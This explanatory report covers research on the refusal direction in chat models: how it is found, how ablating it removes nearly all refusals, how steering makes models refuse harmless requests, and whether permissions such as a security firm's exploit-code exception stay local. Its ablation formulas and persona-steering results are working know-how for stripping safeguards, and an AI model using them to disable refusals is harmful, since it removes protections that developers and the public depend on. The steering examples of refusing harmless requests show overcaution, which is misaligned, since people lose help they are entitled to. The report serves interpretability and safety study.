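# The Single Refusal Direction in Language Models and Whether Permissions Can Stay Local

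## What is the refusal direction?

The refusal direction is a pattern in the internal activity of a chat language model that largely determines whether the model refuses a request. When researchers remove the pattern while the model runs, the model answers requests it would normally refuse. Adding the pattern makes the model refuse harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported both effects in 13 openly available chat models, and most later research on how models refuse builds on that paper.

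Developers train chat models to refuse to help with fraud, malware or weapons, but some people have legitimate reasons to ask for such help, and a developer may want the model to make an exception for them. If nearly all refusals depend on one direction, an exception in one area might make the model more likely to comply in all the others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Almost all chat models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately.

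Each layer computes something from its input vector and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, and the activations that matter here are mostly values of the residual stream.

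Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a token's vector can hold information about earlier tokens but not later ones. The whole request is therefore first available at the end of the prompt. Chat software adds a few fixed marker tokens after each user message, before the reply begins, and researchers who study refusal usually take their measurements at those tokens.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

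A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) repeats the classic example from word vectors, in which "man" minus "woman" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen". The shared difference works as a direction for gender.

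The projection r̂ᵀx measures how far an activation x extends along a direction, where r̂ is a vector of length one pointing that way. It is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. Under the hypothesis that a concept is a direction, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) formulates it, the projection should rise as the concept becomes more present in the text.

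This holds approximately for many concepts. *Representations in Motion* (2026) lists sentiment, emotion and the truth of factual statements as examples, but adds that such directions do not always carry over from one phrasing to another. Some features fit no single direction, so refusal was not guaranteed to have one. Even a projection that rises with refusal might be a by-product rather than a cause. To show that a direction affects behavior, researchers have to change the model's activations along it and observe what the model does.

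### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

The 13 models belonged to the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, and averaged each group. The candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

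r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This method is called difference-in-means. Averaging over 128 prompts removes most of the variation in topic, length and wording, leaving what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. That difference may reflect harmfulness as well as refusal, because these models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and the data therefore can't separate the two. Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" as a convenient label and made no claim about what the direction represents. Later work found a distinct harmfulness direction.

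Directional ablation removes the direction. With r̂ standing for r scaled to length one, each activation x becomes

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term in brackets is how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that much from x in that direction. In two dimensions, if r̂ points along the first axis and x is (3, 4), the projection is 3 and the ablated activation is (0, 4). Ablation always reduces the projection to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token so that no later layer could restore the component.

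Steering goes the other way and adds a multiple of the direction. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues used the plain difference at a single layer:

x′ = x + r

Since r is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, adding r to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful activation.

Subtracting r shifts every activation by the same amount, even those with no refusal component, whereas ablation removes only the refusal component that is present. On harmless prompts that component is close to zero, so ablation barely changes the activations.

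### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include malware, fraud, privacy and physical harm. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies that counted as refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the other models had similar drops. They also added the direction on 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that machine learning can be used for malicious purposes.

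The first result shows that the direction is necessary for refusal, in the sense that removing it eliminates most refusals, and the second shows that it is sufficient, in the sense that adding it causes refusals even when nothing in the request calls for one. Both terms describe rates over a hundred prompts, so they are weaker here than in logic. Sufficiency also doesn't rule out other directions that would induce refusal just as well. Neither test explains how the model gets from the words of a request to a high value along the direction, or from that value to the text of an apology.

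The effect was fairly specific, since scores on general knowledge tests such as MMLU barely changed after ablation. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

Removing the refusal direction was much less effective on Llama-2 7B when the model had its default system prompt, a standing instruction that operators can place ahead of the user's message. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from several models and tried harmful requests from a second test set, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. Llama-2 7B complied with about 80% of the requests without its system prompt but only about 23% with it. The Qwen models stayed between roughly 75% and 84% in both conditions. Llama-2's default prompt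 tells the model at some length to avoid harmful or unethical content, while Qwen's is a bland sentence about being a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues did not think this difference in content alone accounted for the gap.

Whatever the reason, the system prompt must have influenced Llama-2 through something other than this direction, which had been removed in both conditions. This is limited evidence from one model family, but it is relevant to permissions because they also need text in the context to change whether the model complies.

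### How far the finding reaches

All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the ablation on newer models with mixed results. On a held-out set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 0.575 to zero in OLMo-3 and from 1.0 to zero in Qwen2.5. In Llama-3.1 it fell only from 0.9 to 0.475, and the model's accuracy on a separate test of moral judgment fell from 0.75 to 0.604, which suggests that the direction in that model carries more than refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering, no single direction removed most refusals while keeping the output coherent. The best usable candidate reversed 4% of refusals, and another removed 88% but made the output incoherent.

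Written reasoning also affects how well steering works. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, away from refusal on 100 requests that it normally refuses. When they kept the model's original reasoning text, steering reversed only 39% to 43% of the refusals, depending on the token from which they took the direction. That text, full of reasons to decline, sustained the refusals. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, 94% of the refusals were reversed. The direction therefore still has great influence in this model, much of it through the written reasoning. The result comes from one model of 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's largest systems.

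Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method counts a reply that declines in other words as compliance, and one that apologises and then helps as a refusal. To guard against these errors, they also scored replies with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. When Yang and colleagues checked phrase matching against 50 replies they had labelled by hand, it caught only 36% of the refusals. Their replies came from a reasoning model, whose refusals are probably less formulaic than those of the 2024 chat models, so the error in the older figures may be much smaller.

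Arditi and colleagues showed that each of the 13 models has at least one direction with these effects, though the word "single" in the title may suggest there is only one. They computed a difference of means at every layer for each token position at the end of the prompt, scored these candidates on separate validation prompts, and kept the one that worked best. Later studies found other directions. *Minionese* (2026) cites work that identified whole families of directions able to mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect.

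Where the direction comes from is less settled. Arditi and colleagues found that the direction they took from the chat model already separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, the versions before any chat training. This suggests that chat training attached refusal to a distinction the model had already learned. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a direction from the base version of OLMo-3 and compared it with the direction in the chat version. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.155. That is above chance, but it suggests that the chat model's direction is mostly new. Both results can be right, since they come from different models and a direction may separate two groups of prompts in the base model without being the one along which they differ most.

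### An exception for a security firm

Suppose a security firm is hired to test a client's network. To show the client that a software flaw is real, its staff need exploit code, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A chat model would normally refuse to write it. The developer decides to allow it for this firm and gets the model to comply through an instruction in the system prompt, further training on examples, or direct changes to the model's activations. Does this also make the model more likely to help someone write a fraudulent invoice?

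In this report, a permission lets the model answer a kind of request it normally refuses, under stated conditions. In the firm's case, the request must come from the firm and concern exploit code for its authorised tests. A localized permission changes the model's behaviour only where its conditions hold, so the firm gets its code and the model treats everyone else and every other topic as before. Leakage is compliance that spreads from the permitted case to topics or contexts the permission does not cover.

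A permission can leak to other topics, as when the model helps with the fraudulent invoice, or to other contexts, as when it writes exploit code for an anonymous stranger. It could leak in one way and not the other, so a test needs both kinds of request. The test also needs a measurement from before the exception. If, hypothetically, the model helped with 2 of 100 fraud requests before the exception and 12 of 100 after it, the leakage is ten percentage points, however well the exception works for the firm. An average over topics can hide a large rise in one of them. Some leakage may be tolerable, but how much depends on what the uncovered requests could lead to.

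Ablating a single vector removed refusals across all ten JailbreakBench categories, which include both malware and fraud. This is a concern for the developer in this example. But Arditi and colleagues applied the ablation to every token of every prompt, regardless of who was asking or what they asked for, whereas a permission has conditions.

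## Does a single refusal direction imply that every permission spreads?

One argument suggests that any permission must spread. The models that Arditi and colleagues studied use the same direction to refuse requests about malware and requests about fraud. To get exploit code for the security firm, the developer has to somehow lower the activation's value along that direction. The model's refusals of fraud depend on the same value, so they weaken too. On this view, every permission partially ablates the direction, and the developer can only choose how much else the model will permit.

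Fine-tuning makes the argument more plausible. It trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. If the weights that change most write to the refusal direction whatever the topic, training the model to comply with malware requests would also make it refuse fewer fraud requests, even if the training data never mentioned fraud.

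Lowering the value of r̂ᵀx on malware requests does not necessarily lower it on all requests. The value is a single number, but it can depend on many inputs, because x is the product of everything the model has computed about the prompt. Similarly, if several smoke detectors share one alarm bell, disconnecting the kitchen detector leaves the others working. Ablation is like cutting the wire to the bell, which silences it for every room. It shows that refusals of different kinds of requests share a direction, but not whether one kind can be removed without the others.

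### What feeds the refusal direction

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which refusal can be linear. Refusal is causally linear if ablating one direction changes the behavior, and representationally linear if one direction summarizes the relevant activations well. Refusal of harmful requests was linear in both senses. Ablation cut the refusal rate from 65% to 20%, and a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions found for separate tasks. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, was linear in neither sense. Ablating the general direction to reduce over-refusal removed more of the correct refusals than of the mistaken ones.

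Refusal also has topic-specific inputs. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of risk in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, closely matched in topic and sentence form. They took the difference in mean activations between the harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted the part that lay along a general harmfulness direction. Adding the remainder to the model's activations on harmless prompts still caused some refusals. The effect varied by category. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for illegal activity made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless prompts, while the remainder for hate and harassment made it refuse only 1.0%.

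These topic-specific signals are the detectors in the analogy, and a permission for one topic could in principle act on just one of them. But Park and colleagues found that most of the remainders strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they were at right angles to it at the layer where they were added. A change that looks separate from the shared signal at one layer may therefore affect it a few layers later.

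The inputs to refusal also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 and measured how much of the refusal response moved with them. Refusal in that model depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of its causal input came from outside the directions that represent broader moral content. A less detailed check on Llama-3.1 suggested that its refusals draw on the broader moral content. So a permission that acts on the inputs to refusal in one model may not transfer to another.

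### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model computes a refusal score for each request and refuses when the score exceeds 2. Requests for exploit code ("cyber") score 4, fraud scores 3 and weapons score 6. Let p measure how far the model recognises the security firm's authorised context, from 0 for an anonymous stranger to 1 for a clear match. The developer wants the model to answer cyber requests at p = 1 and to treat everything else as before. Three changes would make it answer them:

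- **(a) Uniform cut:** subtract 2.5 from every score.
- **(b) Context cut:** subtract 2.5p from every score.
- **(c) Gated cut:** subtract 2.5p from cyber scores only.

| Request | Before | (a) Uniform cut | (b) Context cut | (c) Gated cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, p = 1 | 4, refuses | 1.5, answers | 1.5, answers | 1.5, answers |
| Fraud, p = 1 | 3, refuses | 0.5, answers | 0.5, answers | 3, refuses |
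| Weapons, p = 1 | 6, refuses | 3.5, refuses | 3.5, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Cyber, p = 0.9 | 4, refuses | 1.5, answers | 1.75, answers | 1.75, answers |
| Cyber, p = 0.5 | 4, refuses | 1.5, answers | 2.75, refuses | 2.75, refuses |
| Fraud, p = 0.5 | 3, refuses | 0.5, answers | 1.75, answers | 3, refuses |
| Cyber, p = 0 | 4, refuses | 1.5, answers | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Fraud, p = 0 | 3, refuses | 0.5, answers | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |

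If the argument for spread is right, the result is the uniform cut. The model now answers cyber and fraud requests from anyone. It still refuses weapons requests, but only because the weapons score started so high.

With the context cut, the model still refuses these requests from strangers, but inside the firm's context it answers fraud requests as well as cyber ones. When the model only partly recognizes the context, it answers fraud requests from p = 0.4 upwards but cyber requests only from p = 0.8. At p = 0.5, it therefore refuses the cyber requests the developer meant to allow and answers fraud requests, which the developer never mentioned. The model answers fraud requests first because their score was closest to the threshold, not because fraud is similar to hacking.

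Something like the context cut exists in real models. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a direction that represents a compliant persona and is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. In two small models, this persona direction influenced whether a refusal the model had already computed appeared in its reply. Activating it in Llama-3.1-8B cut the refusal rate on 313 forbidden prompts from 97% to 2%, though more than half of the replies were then incoherent. One condition thus suppressed refusal on many kinds of prompts, with no sign of restriction by topic.

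The gated cut keeps the score for fraud at 3 in every context, but it lets the model answer some requests that fall just outside the permission. For example, the model answers a request at p = 0.9, with a score of 1.75, even though the request might come from a former employee of the firm or concern a network that the contract doesn't cover.

### Why the gated cut needs a nonlinear gate

The uniform cut subtracts only a constant, and the context cut subtracts only a term proportional to p. The gated cut subtracts 2.5 × p × c, where c is 1 for cyber requests and 0 for others, and no sum of a context term and a topic term can reproduce it. The firm's fraud requests must get no reduction, so the context term must be zero. A stranger's cyber requests must also get no reduction, so the topic term must be zero too. The firm's cyber requests would then get no reduction either.

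The developer cares more about correct refusals than unchanged scores, and adding separate adjustments for context and topic can sometimes produce them. If the developer subtracts 0.6 for the firm's context and 1.6 for cyber, the firm's exploit request scores 1.8 and the model answers it. The firm's fraud request and the stranger's exploit request both score 2.4, so the model still refuses them. But they previously scored 3 and 4, respectively, so they are now much closer to the threshold, and unusual wording could push either below it.

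Even this fails when two customers have opposite permissions. Suppose a bank's fraud team may have sample fake invoices but no exploit code, while the security firm may have exploit code but no fake invoices. If each score is a topic part plus a customer part, the two permitted requests have the same total score as the two forbidden ones, because each pair includes both topics and both customers once. But the permitted pair must total at most 4 and the forbidden pair more than 4, so no such scores exist. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, a textbook example of a rule that no linear classifier can represent.

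A gate is an internal computation that lets one feature act only when another is present, and a single neuron can provide one. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the expression

ReLU(p + c − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 when both p and c are 1, and 0 when either is 0. At p = 0.9 and c = 1 it is 0.9, so multiplying it by 2.5 reproduces the near miss in the table.

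With one neuron per pair of features, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that one layer can compute all the pairs approximately with far fewer neurons than pairs, as long as only a few features are active at once. Their result applies to idealised yes-or-no features and very large networks. It also requires the projection for each feature to be close to 0 when the feature is absent and close to 1 when it is present, which is stricter than being able to tell two groups of prompts apart. If only a thin margin separates the groups, the next layer may be unable to combine the features. A classifier's success at detecting the firm's context in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model could build a gate on it.

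Many current models can also multiply more directly. They use the gated layers that Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, where the multilayer perceptron computes two projections of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two entry by entry. If one projection tracks the context and the other the topic, the product is close to p × c. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that one version of this design is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

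Making the gate steeper helps with near misses, but it also makes the model refuse some authorised requests. ReLU(10p + 10c − 19) is still 1 when p and c are both 1, but at p = 0.9 it is 0, so the model refuses the former employee. At p = 0.95 it is only 0.5, and the cyber score is 2.75. So if one of the firm's own staff describes an authorised job in unfamiliar terms and p comes out at 0.95, the model refuses that request too. No setting of the gate fixes this, because the problem is how well p separates real authorisation from imitations of it.

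There is some evidence of gate-like components in the path to refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. In each model, a head in a middle layer helped start the refusal signal and later heads amplified it. Disabling the early head weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. However, the early head had little influence on behavior. Without it, Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts, and refusals fell to 18 only when Frank intervened on 26 heads together. So context could enter at several stages between content and refusal, but the computation is spread over many components, and no one has shown that any of them computes a permission.

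### Overlapping directions

Spread doesn't require a single direction either. Suppose cyber refusals and fraud refusals had their own unit-length directions, u and v, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Take an activation x that points exactly along v, so that its fraud score vᵀx is 1. Its score along u is 0.5. Ablating u gives

vᵀx′ = vᵀx − (vᵀu)(uᵀx) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

An intervention aimed only at cyber refusals has removed a quarter of the fraud score. For an activation along v, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine between u and v. The loss is 4% at a cosine of 0.2 and 81% at 0.9. Other activations lose more or less, depending on their score along u. If x scored 1 along both directions, the fraud score would drop to 0.5, and if x scored 0 along u, ablation would not change it.

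The cosines between the distinct refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found therefore affect how much an intervention on one weakens the rest. But this leakage comes from applying the intervention to every request. With a working gate, the model could reduce the component along u only for the firm's cyber requests, and the overlap would not weaken other refusals. The number of refusal directions doesn't by itself determine whether a permission spreads, because a permission can stay local with one direction or spread with several.

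### Possible, learned and reliable

The claim that a permission can stay local may mean three things, each harder to establish than the one before: that a network can represent a local permission, that training will produce that representation, or that the permission will apply only under its conditions even on unfamiliar inputs.

Localized permissions are mathematically possible with a gate, and some current models can make the judgment that a gate would need. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which an operation, such as a refund, stays the same while the evidence of authorisation changes. Each scenario has two lawful contexts and two forbidden ones, so a refund might be lawful under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Two of the eight systems they tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, agreed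 with the expert labels on all 160 test cases. Both had the policy and the evidence in the prompt and only had to approve or reject a request, so this result doesn't show that the same judgment would control their own refusals.

A model may not use the information it has. Frank cites earlier work on four models whose Chinese-language replies to politically sensitive prompts ranged from mostly propaganda to mostly accurate answers. A simple classifier could identify the sensitive topics from each model's activations with 94% to 99% accuracy, so all four represented the topic's sensitivity despite replying so differently. Similarly, a model could represent the firm's context and still end up with the uniform cut.

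What a model learns from fine-tuning depends on the examples and on which changes are easy for the training process to make. In a related case, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and scored their replies to 822 other prompts. Replies tended to be less harmful the farther the prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activation space, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If permissions spread in the same way, which is a guess, compliance would fade gradually with distance from the firm's requests instead of stopping at the limit of what the developer allowed.

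The third claim depends on what p measures, and training determines that too. If the firm's name appears in every permitted example, p may come to track the name and ignore the contract, and anyone who types the name would get the exploit code. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can tie behavior tightly to such a cue, using a model deliberately built so that its performance depends on the year mentioned in the task. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. These artificial cases may not resemble what happens by accident, but they show that a model can learn a narrow rule, which supports the possibility of localized permissions, and that results under one condition can be a poor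 guide to results under another.

### Which examples tell the three cuts apart

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on 1,000 exchanges in which the firm asks for exploit code and the model provides it. In the worked example, the uniform, context and gated cuts all give these requests a score of 1.5. They produce the same answers and so have the same training error, which leaves no basis in the data for choosing between them. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because a set of permitted cases never rules out a broader permission that includes them. For the same reason, a test made only of permitted requests couldn't tell the three cuts apart.

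Counting refusals can distinguish the three cuts only on requests where the cuts lead to different responses. The model refuses the weapons request under all three, so a safety test full of extreme requests could show no problem after a uniform cut. The weapons request's score would still have fallen from 6 to 3.5, which is a reason to measure activations as well as count refusals.

If the model refuses a fraud request from the firm, that rules out both the uniform cut and the context cut. But the developer could also have produced a rule that subtracts 2.5 from cyber scores in every context. Under that rule, the model would still refuse the firm's fraud request, but it would give exploit code to strangers. Refusing a cyber request from a stranger rules this out. Near misses, such as the same exploit request with an expired contract or for a network outside the agreement, then show how steep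 the gate is. Each contrast changes one condition and keeps the rest of the request as close as possible to a permitted one.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, developed this method for language tests in general. They made small edits to existing test items that changed the correct answer, and counted a model as consistent only if it got both the original item and all its edited versions right. On ten datasets, models scored markedly lower on the edited items, by up to 25%. The models' original scores partly reflected shortcuts that worked on the usual test items.

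The experiment by Jing and colleagues shows that testing permissions on only lawful or only forbidden requests can be misleading. Qwen3Guard, a content-safety filter, approved all 80 lawful requests, but it also approved 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B let through no forbidden operations but completed only ten of the lawful ones. The system blocked 58 of the 80 forbidden requests because it couldn't read the model's output, and only 22 because the model correctly denied them. A low leakage figure therefore means little without checking that permitted requests still succeed and that the refusals are real.

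Training data can also include contrasting examples. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety model trained on about 4.4 million samples, including pairs in which a language model had rewritten a safe text to make it unsafe. The two texts share most of their content, so the model can't infer the label from the topic alone, and training favours attention to finer details. For the security firm, the equivalent would be to pair each permitted exploit request with a refused fraud request from the firm and a refused exploit request from someone else.

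Training on such pairs would penalise the uniform cut and the context cut, and testing on held-out pairs would reveal them. Neither training nor testing can prove that the gated cut is in place. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every input near a given example. An impostor's request may be among the unlabelled inputs.

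## Does the model judge harm separately from deciding to refuse?

A permission could lead the model to give the security firm exploit code in two ways. It could stop the model from judging exploit code for an authorised test as harmful. Or it could act after that judgment, so that the model still judges the request as harmful but answers it anyway. The second way works only if judging harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, which they aren't if the refusal direction is just the model's measure of harm.

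### Two tokens, two signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones that they refuse. They recorded activations in chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The only tokens between these two are the chat template's fixed markers, which add no information about the request. But the models refused fewer harmful instructions when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

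At each of the two tokens, Zhao and colleagues built one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the exceptions lay closer to, namely harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, both kinds of exception lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last prompt token, both lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. For example, a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token and to the harmless cluster at the last prompt token. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but none sorted both kinds of exception by harm in all three models.

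Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the clusters at the last prompt token. The model might have revised its judgment by then and might answer a harmful request because it now represents the request as harmless. The clusters would look the same under either explanation, so the researchers intervened on the activations to find out which was correct.

### The reply-inversion test

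Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction with the same difference-in-means method that Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction, but at the last instruction token. They found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama-2. Yet adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions represent different things.

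In the reply-inversion test, the prompt states that a user wants to make a cake and asks whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply and "No" a refusal, so reversing them helps distinguish judging a request harmful from refusing it. Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

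In the cake example, the answer may have stayed "No" because the model's judgment didn't change, or because the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely whatever it means. A second example, about making a bomb, is more informative. The unsteered answer is "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes it to "No", as expected. Adding the refusal direction also changes it to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could do no harm. A direction that represented harm should not have that effect. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards the words of a refusal even when they give the wrong answer.

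This result depends partly on the fixed answers. According to one reply in the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, without them the steered model sometimes declines instead of addressing the question, and sometimes answers with something like "No".

Other studies disagree about how separate the two signals are. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found a low cosine similarity between harm and refusal, but traced it largely to over-refusal of harmless prompts with alarming keywords and withdrew its claim that refusal relies on a separate feature. This weakens arguments based on cosine similarity more than it weakens the steering results. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a sharper separation than Zhao and colleagues did, since even strongly amplifying the harm signal did not make its models refuse. If that holds generally, a harm judgment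 isn't enough to cause a refusal, and something else must connect the two.

The signals also arise in different parts of the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model whose middle layers detect harm similarly across languages, but which refuses more reliably in some languages than others. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm signal at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It was also much larger in late layers, growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. A request can therefore register as harmful in this model's middle layers without leading to a refusal.

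### The harm judgment after refusal is gone

If a model judges harm separately from deciding to refuse, removing refusal should leave the harm judgment in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found "minimal impact" on their internal judgment of harm. The models complied with requests that their activations still represented as harmful.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested the same idea on 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and a published version of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC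 of 0.982, and removing refusal changed the figure by at most 0.003.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect the same harm signal in the activations of base models, before any chat training. In chat models, the multilayer perceptrons pushed more strongly towards refusal than in base models, and more specifically on harmful prompts. This fits earlier evidence from Arditi and colleagues on base models.

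The ability to write harmful content may be separate from both judging harm and refusing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting certain weights impaired harmful answers but not refusals, and that another intervention did the reverse. After the deletion, models sometimes refused when asked only to explain or detect harm. The paper interprets refusal as blocking abilities that safety training leaves intact. If so, a permission would remove the block for some requests without having to teach the model anything about exploits.

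A lasting harm judgment is also useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by its position relative to the harmful and harmless clusters. They report that on Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But if the permission lifts the refusal and leaves the harm judgment unchanged, Latent Guard would presumably flag the security firm's exploit requests as well. The developer would then have to configure the detector to account for the permission.

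### Harm signals for different topics

Zhao and colleagues also computed directions for separate categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. The forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests, without testing the idea, that this could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes makes it unsafe in others. Fine-tuning may mostly change the refusal signals that the categories share. The post proposes training that acts on the harm representation directly. If this is right, the topic-specific signal comes before refusal, and the security firm's permission for cyber requests would have a better chance of staying local if it acted on that signal.

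The study of 11 risk categories by Park and colleagues tested what these topic-specific signals do. In one of its matched pairs, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its harmless partner asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. What remains of a category's harm signal without the general one, which they call the category residual, is

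ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

where v_c is the harm vector for category c, taken at the last instruction token, and v̂_g is the general harm vector scaled to length one. If the general vector contained everything that makes a request harmful, the residual would carry only the topic, and adding it to a request about baking should not make the request seem harmful.

In some categories it did. Park and colleagues measured harm judgments with the reply-inversion question and counted refusals in a separate test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for illegal activity made the model refuse 7.1% of prompts, as mentioned earlier, but raised the share of harmless requests that it called harmful by only 5.1 percentage points. The residual for hate, harassment and violence made it refuse only 1.0% of prompts but raised that share by 60.6 points. Those refusal rates represent about seven prompts and one prompt,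 so it is uncertain which category causes more refusals. The evidence is much clearer that the hate residual can change most of the model's harm judgments while causing almost no refusals. This happened even though Park and colleagues added the residual at more tokens in the refusal test than in the judgment test, which should have made refusals easier to produce.

This contrast is an exception, since categories that raised harm judgments more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.81 and 0.94 in the other two models. The three models were very similar in which residuals carry harm (0.89 to 0.97) and less similar in which cause refusal (0.59 to 0.80). One possible explanation is that models learn similar notions of harm from similar text, while each developer's safety training determines how its model responds to harm.

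A permission for one topic also needs information about that topic to be available where the model forms its refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for this information at the last prompt token. A simple classifier could predict from that token's activation whether a model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across seven models. They trained a second classifier on the same token in Qwen2.5-7B to identify ten categories of harm. It used only harmful prompts, 10,583 for training and 982 for testing, so it couldn't succeed by telling harmful from harmless. Its AUROC averaged 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate, and fell to 0.497 when the researchers shuffled the training labels.

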